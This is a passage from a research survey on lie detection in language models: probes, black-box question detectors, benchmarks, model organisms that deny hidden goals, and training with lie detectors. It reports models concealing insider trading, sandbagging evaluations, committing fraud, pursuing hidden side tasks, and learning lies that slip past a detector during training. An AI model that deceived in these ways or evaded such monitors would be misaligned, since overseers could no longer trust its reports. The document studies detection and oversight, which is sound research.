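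Even an accurate probe might not show what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle always gets stock prices wrong. That person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or invest based on them. A probe could likewise extract correct answers from information that the model uses in some other way.

They still considered it an empirical question whether language models have beliefs, and thought beliefs might well help a model predict text. Their follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), sets out four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

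### Replies to the objection

Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave the most thorough reply in *The Geometry of Truth*. They used simple statements about cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and included negations and opposites in the training data. Their probes transferred well in the two larger Llama 2 models they tested. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data mainly improved accuracy on other negated statements.

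They also checked whether the probes were just measuring how probable a text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true statements of this kind from false ones, so the truth probes must have been measuring something else.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model used what the probe had found by adding the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measuring how far this moved the model towards calling them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as it was in true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found by subtracting averages scored 0.85. One found by logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33, although the two probes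 classified statements about equally well. But a direction's effect on the model doesn't prove that it represents truth. The direction for probable text scored 0.70, even though probes trained on that text were poor at recognizing true statements. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

On the deeper objection, they conceded that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". They also left deception out of their study.

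Later evidence favors Levinstein and Herrmann. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a truth probe on statements and their negations, then tested it where the correct answer broke an instruction. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model might give "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.07, so it nearly always ranked the false answer that followed the instruction as truer. A new probe scored 1.0 after training that included questions where the instructions demanded a false answer. But von Klinski and colleagues had designed its training data to remove this confusion, and they expect that others remain, which researchers can correct for only once they have thought of them.

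### Asking unrelated questions

People outside an AI company usually can't see a model's activations. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a black-box detector on the guess that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently. The detector asks 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, resetting the conversation to that point after each answer. Logistic regression turns the answers into a probability that the model lied.

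Half of the questions are about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" Ten are about facts, and the other 14 have no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless because GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying.

Pacchiardi and colleagues developed the detector on 1,280 honest answers and 1,280 lies from GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model normally got the question right. Without further training, the detector gave these results:

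| Source of the lies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instructed to lie about new topics | Above 0.99 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 in 52 role-play scenarios with a reason to lie | 0.76 |
| Models agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the yes-or-no answers raised the last figure to 0.74. The detector therefore worked best on lies like those it was trained on and less well on lies that a model told for a purpose, which matter more for safety.

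The detector's output closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96. It did not simply react to false statements. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It could flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet done so, and it could miss one that lied once and then answered honestly, as a model that lies only when it has something to hide would do.

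Choosing a threshold was a problem here too. A single threshold would have worked almost perfectly in many of the experiments, but others needed different thresholds, and finding the right one requires labeled lies. Pacchiardi and colleagues hoped that even a skilled liar would struggle with questions that have no right answer. They did not test this on a model trained to evade the detector, and could not explain why such questions worked.

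### The strongest early result

The best-known probe of the period came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested whether probes trained on simple examples could catch more realistic deception by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model.

They compared two main training sets. The first placed an instruction to be honest or dishonest before a true statement from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, and they left out the activations from the end of the statement. The second used short role-play scenarios, inspired by those of Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They also built a minimal probe from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", by subtracting the activations for "No" from those for "Yes". According to von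 Klinski and colleagues, this probe's direction worked in the opposite way from what was expected, so its designers chose the sign that fitted their results.

In one test, the model acted as a stock trader and concealed that it had traded on inside information. In another, it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. Across the test sets, the probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it reportedly caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the threshold code that lowers the detection rate to 73.2%.

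The insider-trading result is more impressive because the probe had to detect a lie very different from its training examples. But the 1% false-positive rate applies to ordinary requests, and honest replies about a suspicious trade might trigger the probe far more often.

The first training set also has a weakness, since its labels record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two agree when both instructions are equally common:

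½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d is the share of responses in which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% when told to deceive, 77.5% of the labels are right. In a further check, probes could distinguish the two instructions even when the responses contained nothing to lie about. In Apollo's version, the statement was true under both instructions, so only tests on real deception, not success on the training data, could show that the probe detected lies.

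Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were more cautious than many designers of image defenses had been. They thought probes were promising for future monitoring but did not yet perform well enough to be a robust defense against deception.

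## 2025 and 2026: independent tests of lie detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors for adversarial images in 2017, and most did poorly even against attackers who didn't know about them. Researchers who tested lie detectors in 2025 and 2026 found a similar weakness. These detectors did badly even though nobody had trained a model to evade them, because the lies in the new tests differed from the ones their designers had used.

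*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first broad tests. It contains lies induced by prompts and lies from models trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, the linear probe from Apollo Research and the unrelated-questions detector of Pacchiardi and colleagues both had a balanced accuracy close to 50% in many of the benchmark's settings. They add that Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got poor results from similar probes on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

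EleutherAI, a research group that later used the same definition of lying, explains that such a test treats the answer a model gives consistently without pressure as its belief, and counts it as a lie when the model contradicts that answer elsewhere. The test assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes.

### What does the model believe?

That assumption can fail, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) showed in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and it was very hard to make it say otherwise without convincing evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it did not hold on to the claim in the same way. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so,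 a lie detector that labels "I am Qwen" as honest is right, but the test would count this as a missed lie.

Role-play causes a different problem. MASK is an honesty benchmark that xAI uses in its risk management framework. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent whom the US president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with fiction, describing its own rigid posture and steady gaze before assuring the president that all the documents were safe. MASK would label this dishonest, but an author who writes dialogue for a lying character is not lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to stop role-playing after such scenarios, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini. When asked what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

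In the insider-trading scenario, where Apollo's probe had its most impressive result, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, so the same objection applies.

Smith and colleagues were mainly interested in strategic deception, where a model says something because of the effect it will have on the listener's beliefs. They contrast this with reflexes. A dog that wants to play outside may whine at the door and make its owner think it needs the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to tell whether the dog is trying to mislead its owner is to see whether it gives up when the owner is obviously skeptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also have learned a reflex, and a detector that catches it might not catch strategic deception.

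If the definition of a lie leaves out intentions, researchers don't have to show that the model had a plan, but they still have to know what it believes. They can take the model's written reasoning as evidence of its beliefs, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models. But the test then contains only lies that the model has spelled out, so a detector that merely recognizes such reasoning would score well.

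These problems affect real labels. One part of *Liars' Bench* asks multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects and tells the model that a correct answer would help someone cause harm. It counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model can normally answer the question. Smith and colleagues tried an early version on Gemma 3 27B, which often picked a wrong letter and immediately explained that this was deliberate, so it was not really trying to deceive anyone. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama 3.3 70B's answers, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on supposedly honest answers. Roughly a third of the underlying questions may have a wrong or ambiguous answer key. Cooney and colleagues were unsure how much this had affected published results.

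### Thirteen models that deny what they know

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 new model organisms and checked the models' beliefs more carefully. The models cover seven kinds of hidden behavior and were made from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some invent citations when asked about AI safety, some deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English, and some hold a fixed belief about the user's gender. All of them deny the behavior when asked directly.

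To make one, they wrote a prompt describing the hidden behavior and collected the original model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. A second model made small corrections to the answers. They then trained the original model on the corrected answers without the prompt, so that it would behave as if the prompt were always there.

They counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning clearly expressed the belief it was denying. Since they had also trained the models on written reasoning, they looked for signs of the belief in tasks unlike the training questions. For example, they asked a model that should believe the user is a woman to translate "I went to the bakery" and "I was very pleased" into French, where the word endings depend on the speaker's gender. It used the feminine forms, *allée* and *contente*. Across such tasks, the older Qwen organisms assumed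 the intended gender in 60% of cases and the newer ones in 78%. Many of the tasks can be done without assuming a gender, so 100% isn't expected. An earlier organism from another team, which should have believed that the user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time.

Many older model organisms used Llama 3.3 70B, which is a poor choice for this work because its statements about itself are unreliable. Before any special training, it was asked about four hidden behaviors it did not have, and it incorrectly reported having them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. The two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

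Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the conversation and the model's written reasoning
- Apollo's probe, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest
- a new "did-you-lie" probe, which asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes or no
- the unrelated-questions detector, with 50 questions

They first tested the detectors on prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlations between capability and detector performance were between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. This is good news for lie detection because people most need to check the most capable models.

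The results for the trained liars were much worse. The table gives medians, except for the judge's first figure, which is the range for the two original Qwen models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
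| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes ranked trained lies equally well, but only the did-you-lie probe's threshold was still of some use on them.

The judge scored 0.82 partly because Cooney and colleagues had excluded every lie that the model's reasoning did not reveal, and then gave the judge that reasoning. The judge also depends on written reasoning. On prompted lies, its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60 for four older Llama and Gemma models that answer without writing out any reasoning, and at least 0.85 for all but one of the other models.

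Cooney and colleagues tested whether training caused the drop or this kind of lie was already hard to detect. They gave an untrained Qwen model the prompt about the user's gender and ran the detectors on its denials. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions did no better than chance in balanced accuracy, so they failed on this kind of lie with or without the training. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted denials, so its later drop probably came from the training.

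Checking beliefs first also limits what such a test can measure. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must find out what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. So the test can include only lies that somebody can already detect. It would miss lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning or other behavior, which are the ones people most want a detector for. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal", though they may still be useful alongside other tools.

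### The corrected 2025 result

Cooney and colleagues also repeated Apollo's 2025 experiment. They could reproduce the published detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code.

The code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. It should have averaged the scores within each reply and used the average that only 1% of ordinary replies exceeded.

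An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are 98 long replies of 200 tokens, where no token scores above 1, and two short replies of two tokens each. Both tokens score 4 in one short reply and 5 in the other. Only four of the 19,604 pooled tokens score above 1, so the pooled threshold is at most 1, and both short replies exceed it. The false positive rate is then 2%, twice the intended rate. To flag only one reply in 100, the threshold has to be at least 4, and the detector then no longer flags a deceptive reply that scores 3.

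With the correct threshold, the detection rate on Apollo's role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the published figure must have been measured at a false positive rate above 1%. The correction does not affect the probe's AUROC. It is also much milder than the one-line fixes that brought the image defense Sabre down to zero. Catching 73% of lies at a 1% false positive rate is still a good result, at least on that test.

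### Recognizing a kind of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested a possible explanation for the poor results. Many detectors had learned from lies that the model under test had not written, so they may have picked up the wrong features. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labeled examples of models' own honest and dishonest answers, in 12 settings, and trained Gemma 3 models to judge whether they themselves had lied in a conversation.

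AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than the same model achieved with a suitable prompt and no training. Neither training for longer nor combining more datasets closed this gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

Detectors trained on one kind of lie did work on similar kinds. A detector trained on models that denied having an ability also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. But one trained on lies about facts did not work on role-play, and detectors trained on other lies almost never caught deliberate underperformance.

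Wrong labels may explain part of this. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. In one setting, where models judged statements presented as their own, 46% of the labels changed. Some supposed lies had been random changes of answer. A hint about the user's opinion can move a model's answer towards or away from that opinion, and the original rule counted every change towards it as a lie.

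In other cases, the model may not have known the truth about itself. Hopkins and colleagues put a star next to a wrong option. A model that had seen starred options turn out correct would choose it, then justify the choice without mentioning the star. If the model has no access to the real cause of its choice, it is unknowingly making up an explanation, and training could not teach it to report this as a lie.

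Larger models did much better without any training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 from prompts alone. Models also detected lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. But prompts had elicited these lies, and nobody had trained the models to maintain them, so the result does not contradict the drop that Cooney and colleagues measured.

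A detector can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows this with a game where a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to read either one. If it learned to read the expected answer, it will rank every case the wrong way round when the model talks to a rival, because the expected answer is then always the opposite of the true bit.

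This happened with a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned, through rewards, to lie to every rival. The probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The comparison isn't quite even, because the second probe had about twice as many examples and had seen labeled lies. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it. But the activations clearly still contained the information, so concluding from the 0.006 that the model had learned to hide the truth would have been a mistake. Von Klinski and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.07 with a probe that scored false answers higher when those followed instructions, which looks like the same confusion.

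In the game, when a new probe was trained for each of 14 prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once and kept fixed, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. Researchers usually retrain the probe when they compare models, so differences that seem to come from the model can come from the retraining.

### A contest between detectors

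In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector. The organizers came from Cadenza Labs, whose members had helped write *Liars' Bench*, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers access to large models. Under the rules in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams would prepare the lies, and a detector's rank would depend on its average AUROC on hidden tests.

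One track allowed only text. Detectors could question the suspect model and consult a small judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. The other track also gave access to the suspect's internals. EleutherAI, which led both tracks for most of the month, published results for the two validation sets, called Iris and Notus. These are average AUROCs over three families of models:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' text-reading judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
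| Organizers' three probes | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The organizers' judge beat all three of their probes overall, but only because of Iris, which it had nearly solved before the contest began. On Notus, the judge and the probes all performed close to chance.

EleutherAI's text-only detector used the same small judge in a more controlled way. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then listed the factual claims in the reply. After that, it judged twice whether the reply was honest, with the order of the two possible verdicts swapped the second time. For the track with internals, EleutherAI mostly reused this method, added the suspect's own verdict on its conversation, and consulted a probe only in a few special cases.

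On the last day, the team SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI with about 0.95 on text alone and 0.97 with internals. These validation scores probably overstate the detectors' performance, because teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes. EleutherAI's two researchers and their coding agents tried around 290 versions. The organizers planned to decide the final ranking on data that no team had seen.

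EleutherAI found that a judge that sees only the text often does well by using its own knowledge to guess what the suspect knows. Models learn from much the same text, so they tend to know the same things. EleutherAI picked 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every one with the same polite "I don't know," so the replies contained no clue about which were lies. Three judges still told them apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a small judge could answer each question predicted the lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

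The judges are therefore partly checking facts, which helped them in this contest because many of the lies were about facts anyone could look up. Such a judge would have little evidence to use if a model lied about its own goals or about a result that only the model had worked out.

EleutherAI also ran five linear probes on a wider collection of 28 tests. Each probe did very well on some tests but ranked lies below honest statements on at least one.

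### Larger and more varied training sets

The best case for probes comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, who blamed earlier failures on narrow training data and small probes. They built a collection of 163,016 conversations called FIBS. Most are conversations from older datasets that already contain an honest or dishonest answer, followed by an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The model replies yes or no. "Yes" is a lie if the earlier answer was dishonest, and "No" is a lie if it was honest, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing only the word or only the earlier misbehavior. This rules out one confusion of the kind found in the game with allies and rivals.

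They also used larger probes. The most complex was a small neural network that combined activations from six layers and many tokens.

One set of tests involved AI agents doing computer work. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden task the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and used probes to score the answer "No." The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one environment and 0.980 in the other, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agent's actions. These small differences matter at a strict threshold. With 1% false positives, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. The probe also cost far less to run.

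The comparison favored the probes in some ways. The monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, and some of the strongest commercial models did poorly because their providers blocked many requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues set every threshold on the same runs they reported, so a company that had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. The agents were also instructed to misbehave, and instructed misbehavior may be easier to detect than misbehavior that comes from training.

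They therefore also used seven of the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues, and added one of their own. For five of the eight, the probe separated lies about hidden goals from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.90 or higher. For the two with beliefs about gender, it scored 0.81 and 0.83. The median was 0.91, a real improvement on the 0.75 that the older probes scored on a similar set of organisms. But the researchers got the same median with a much simpler method, which compared the probability that the model would admit to lying with the probability that it would deny it. So the larger probe added little to the information already in the model's output probabilities. Once again, a reader of the model's reasoning could also identify the lies.

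On the eighth organism, which underperforms at mathematics, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model did not really believe it had this goal when they asked. When the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is reasonable, but they looked for it only after the probe had failed, and almost any missed lie could be explained the same way.

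Their own organism recommends a fictional cloud company, but only to users the prompt identifies as business customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to users on the free plan. Perhaps the model does not believe it has the goal when talking to a free user, in which case the probe was right. Either way, an auditor who tested only the free version would have found almost nothing.

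For the three largest models, the probes kept improving as the researchers increased the training set from about 3,000 conversations to 153,000. Every sample drew equally on all 28 parts of the collection, so this measures the effect of more data, not more kinds of data. Hopkins and colleagues had found that adding kinds of lies did not help, though they used a smaller model and trained its answers instead of a probe.

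Other results are mixed as well. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues published more targeted pairs of training instructions in February 2026. When Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo's probe on them, its balanced accuracy on prompted lies rose from 0.85 to 0.91 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for Qwen 3.5 27B. The median over all models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Kumar (2026) traced some probe failures to narrow training data and repaired them by adding texts in other styles.

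In November, FAR.AI released another collection, *SynthDeception* (2026), with synthetic but realistic tasks for AI agents in several fields. It provides training data for new probes and a test for those trained on FIBS.

### Deceiving without lying

These detectors do not target paltering or silence. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) turned real US court cases into 159 scenarios in which a model has an opportunity to commit fraud but is not told to. In some, it could make a false claim, such as describing product tests as "independent" when the company had paid for them. In others, it could withhold something important, such as a regulatory investigation that clients would want to know about.

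Across 20 models, 3.0% of responses were fraudulent when the model advised a user, 14.7% when it drafted messages and 21.4% when it acted for the user directly. The models concealed facts more often than they misrepresented them. Concealment can involve false statements, but concealment without them may become more common as agents take on longer jobs and report back on them. EleutherAI points out that such a report can be distorted or incomplete without containing a clearly false claim, which makes it hard to label.

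Asking a direct question is a partial remedy. If a user asks whether anything was left out, an agent that has omitted something has to admit it or lie, and a detector can examine the answer. Smith and colleagues suggested asking such questions, and FAR.AI's tests with agents relied on them. They work best when the user already suspects what the agent left out. In one of FAR.AI's two environments, where the runs were long, general questions produced too many false positives, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

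## 2025 and 2026: training language models with a lie detector

In all of these tests, the detectors played no part in training the models they scored. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models on preferences that a lie detector had helped to produce, then counted how often the models lied. Depending on the settings, the models lied in fewer than 10% of replies or in more than 90%.

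Developers often train chatbots on preferences. A rater compares two replies to the same request, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. If a false reply looks better than an honest one and the rater can't check it, training rewards the lie. An expert could check, but Cundy (2025) estimated in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that closely examining a single coding transcript can cost thousands of dollars.

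A lie detector could reduce this cost by choosing which replies the experts see. Cundy and Gleave called their version of this idea SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors). It has three steps:

1. Experts label a small number of replies as honest or deceptive, and the developer trains a probe on them.
2. The probe scores a much larger collection of replies. Experts judge the ones it flags, and cheap raters judge the rest.
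3. The developer trains the model on the resulting preferences.

The detector affects the reward only through the labels. Cundy and Gleave thought it generally unwise to optimize against a monitor and did not present the method as safe, but they expected developers to adopt something like it to save money. Alerting raters when a probe flags a possible lie would be equivalent.

When lies are rare, a detector can greatly reduce the number of replies experts need to check. In one of their examples, 10% of 120,000 replies are lies, and the detector catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. Experts label 3,000 replies to find the 300 lies needed to train the detector, then label the 15,000 replies it flags. If they checked 18,000 replies at random instead, they would catch only 15% of the lies.

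### The dataset and the rewards

Cundy and Gleave used commercial language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 conversations. Each has background facts, a user's question, an honest reply and a deceptive reply that contradicts the facts. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it happened.

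The facts are in the model's prompt, so there is less doubt about what the model believes than in many earlier tests. But anyone who reads the whole conversation can spot the lie, so the dataset does not test the situations where a white-box detector would be most useful.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer, trained on 5% of the conversations, and its AUROC on the rest was 0.993. Its input always came from the original model's activations, even when it scored replies from the trained model, so training could not change that input for a given reply.

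A fixed rule stood in for the raters. It used the rewards that Hollinsworth and colleagues later adopted: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. With these rewards, the same formula gives an undetected lie a 73% chance of being preferred to the truth and a detected lie a 12% chance. The paper prints 5% instead of 12%, but 5% is the chance that a detected lie is preferred to an undetected one. FAR.AI's summary of the study, *Avoiding AI Deception*, correctly reports that raters prefer the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time.

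### When lying should pay

Suppose a model lies without adapting to the detector, which catches a share t of its lies. The average reward for a lie is then

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Cundy and Gleave give this formula and use it to show that lying gets an average reward of −0.4 when the detector catches 80% of lies. They do not calculate the detection rate above which honesty gets the higher reward, but the formula allows a rough estimate. Telling the truth always gets a reward of 1, and 2 − 3t is greater than 1 only if t, the share of lies caught, is less than one third. So a detector that caught even half of all lies should be enough to make honesty the better choice.

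The preferences lead to almost the same estimate. If the detector catches 70% of lies, the cheap raters judge the other 30%. The lie wins in 73% of the pairs they judge and 12% of the rest, which is about 30% of all pairs (0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 12%). It wins in more than half only if the detector catches less than about 38% of lies. A reward model that treated all lies alike would therefore give the truth a higher reward at any detection rate above about 38%.

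In the experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their replies when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of the lies in the dataset. At 70%, a model that lied without adapting to the detector would have received an average reward of −0.1, far less than for telling the truth. Training probably selected for lies that the detector misses, which receive a reward of 2. This is consistent with the measurements, in which the detector almost never flagged the trained models' lies at the threshold used for labeling.

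The estimate is rough because the models learned from a reward model's imperfect copy of these rewards, and a penalty kept them close to their starting point. But the gap between one third and 70% is wide, so a detector's true positive rate on lies collected before training is a poor guide to how many lies it will catch afterwards.

### Three factors that decided the outcome

Detection rate had the clearest effect on how often the model lied. The trained model lied in 8 of 100 test replies when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93 when it caught 57%. Most of those 93 lies scored below the threshold used in labeling, but many scored well above the honest replies in the dataset. A lower threshold would have caught some of them but also produced more false positives.

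The training method also affected how often models lied. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several replies to each prompt (eight in this study), scores them with a reward model, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns only from the fixed pairs in the dataset, so the model never tries out its own replies. Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of replies at realistic detection rates, and in at most 65% even with the weakest detectors.

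Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A model that writes its own replies gets feedback on each one, so it can learn which lies earn a high reward. A model that sees only one fixed pair of replies per question has trouble learning what separates a detected lie from an undetected one. It mostly learns how often raters prefer lies, and it lies gradually more often as the detector gets weaker. But DPO also uses no reward model and generally produces weaker models, so part of the apparent honesty of DPO-trained models may come from learning less overall.

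The original Llama model lied in 22% of its replies before any of this training, so a rate just under 25% is also not much of an achievement. Many of the original model's lies came when the prompt described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie, or when the lie was harmless. The model that learned from its own replies with a 95% detector ended up lying much less often than the original.

The third factor was the penalty for drifting from a reference model. GRPO maximized

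reward − β · KL(model ‖ reference)

where the KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference was the same Llama model after a short round of training on the preferred replies, and it rarely lied. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising β from 0 to 0.5 reduced the share of deceptive replies from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. With one that caught 91%, the penalty made much less difference. It also made no significant difference to models trained with DPO.

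The penalty keeps the model similar to the reference model, so it helps only if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave also warn that developers of reasoning models are using weaker and weaker penalties.

They recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of relevant lies, training on fixed pairs, and strongly penalizing drift from an honest reference. They also recommend using a separate detector that plays no part in labeling to check whether the model has adapted to the first one.

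### Why strong detectors worked

An undetected lie earned the highest reward even with a strong detector, but a strong detector left few undetected lies in the training data. Of the 58,500 training pairs, about 23,400 contain an undetected lie if the detector catches 60% of lies, and about 2,900 do if it catches 95%. With so few examples, the reward model could not learn how undetected lies differed from detected ones, so it gave nearly all lies a low score.

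To test this explanation, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the true reward of each reply instead of the raters' noisy choices. It learned faster, and models trained with it needed a stronger detector to become honest: one that caught about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model by the same comparison. (Elsewhere they put the ordinary model's turning point at 70% to 75%.)

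The explanation is probably incomplete. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of deceptive replies rose from about 25% to 90%, but the share of undetected lies that the better reward model recognized rose only from about 35% to 55%.

This resembles gradient masking in that the weakness is still there but the search can't find it, so a more capable reward model might. Unlike anyone defending an image classifier, the developer controls the search and can choose to keep it weak.

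Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a case where comparing expected rewards does predict the outcome. They asked a model whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward of b, and nobody checked it. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. If the model finds such an input in a share p of its attempts, trying to expose a bug has a higher expected reward than falsely answering "correct" when p · r > b. One of their models had p = 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b.

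They tested this rule in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. None of the runs above the threshold ended in widespread bluffing. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest, because practice raised p in time. When they instead gave rewards at random, with the same average at the start, practice did not increase the reward, and all nine runs below the threshold ended in widespread bluffing.

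These experiments used small models, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, but they are a useful contrast to Cundy and Gleave's because the checker could not be fooled and a bluff always earned the same amount. In Cundy and Gleave's setup, the reward for a lie depends on whether the detector catches it, so training can raise the average reward for lying from 2 − 3t towards 2.

Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a probe on a set of logic puzzles before training and kept it fixed. In the models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original threshold, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles on which bluffing was possible. The probe played no part in training, so a detector's threshold can become outdated even without pressure to evade the detector.

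### Models with up to 405 billion parameters

Larger models could make the method safer, because probes tend to work better on them, or more dangerous, because larger reward models learn more from a few examples. In June 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues published tests of SOLiD on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and on Qwen models with up to 32 billion. A fixed β lets some models drift further than others, so the researchers adjusted the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15 for every model.

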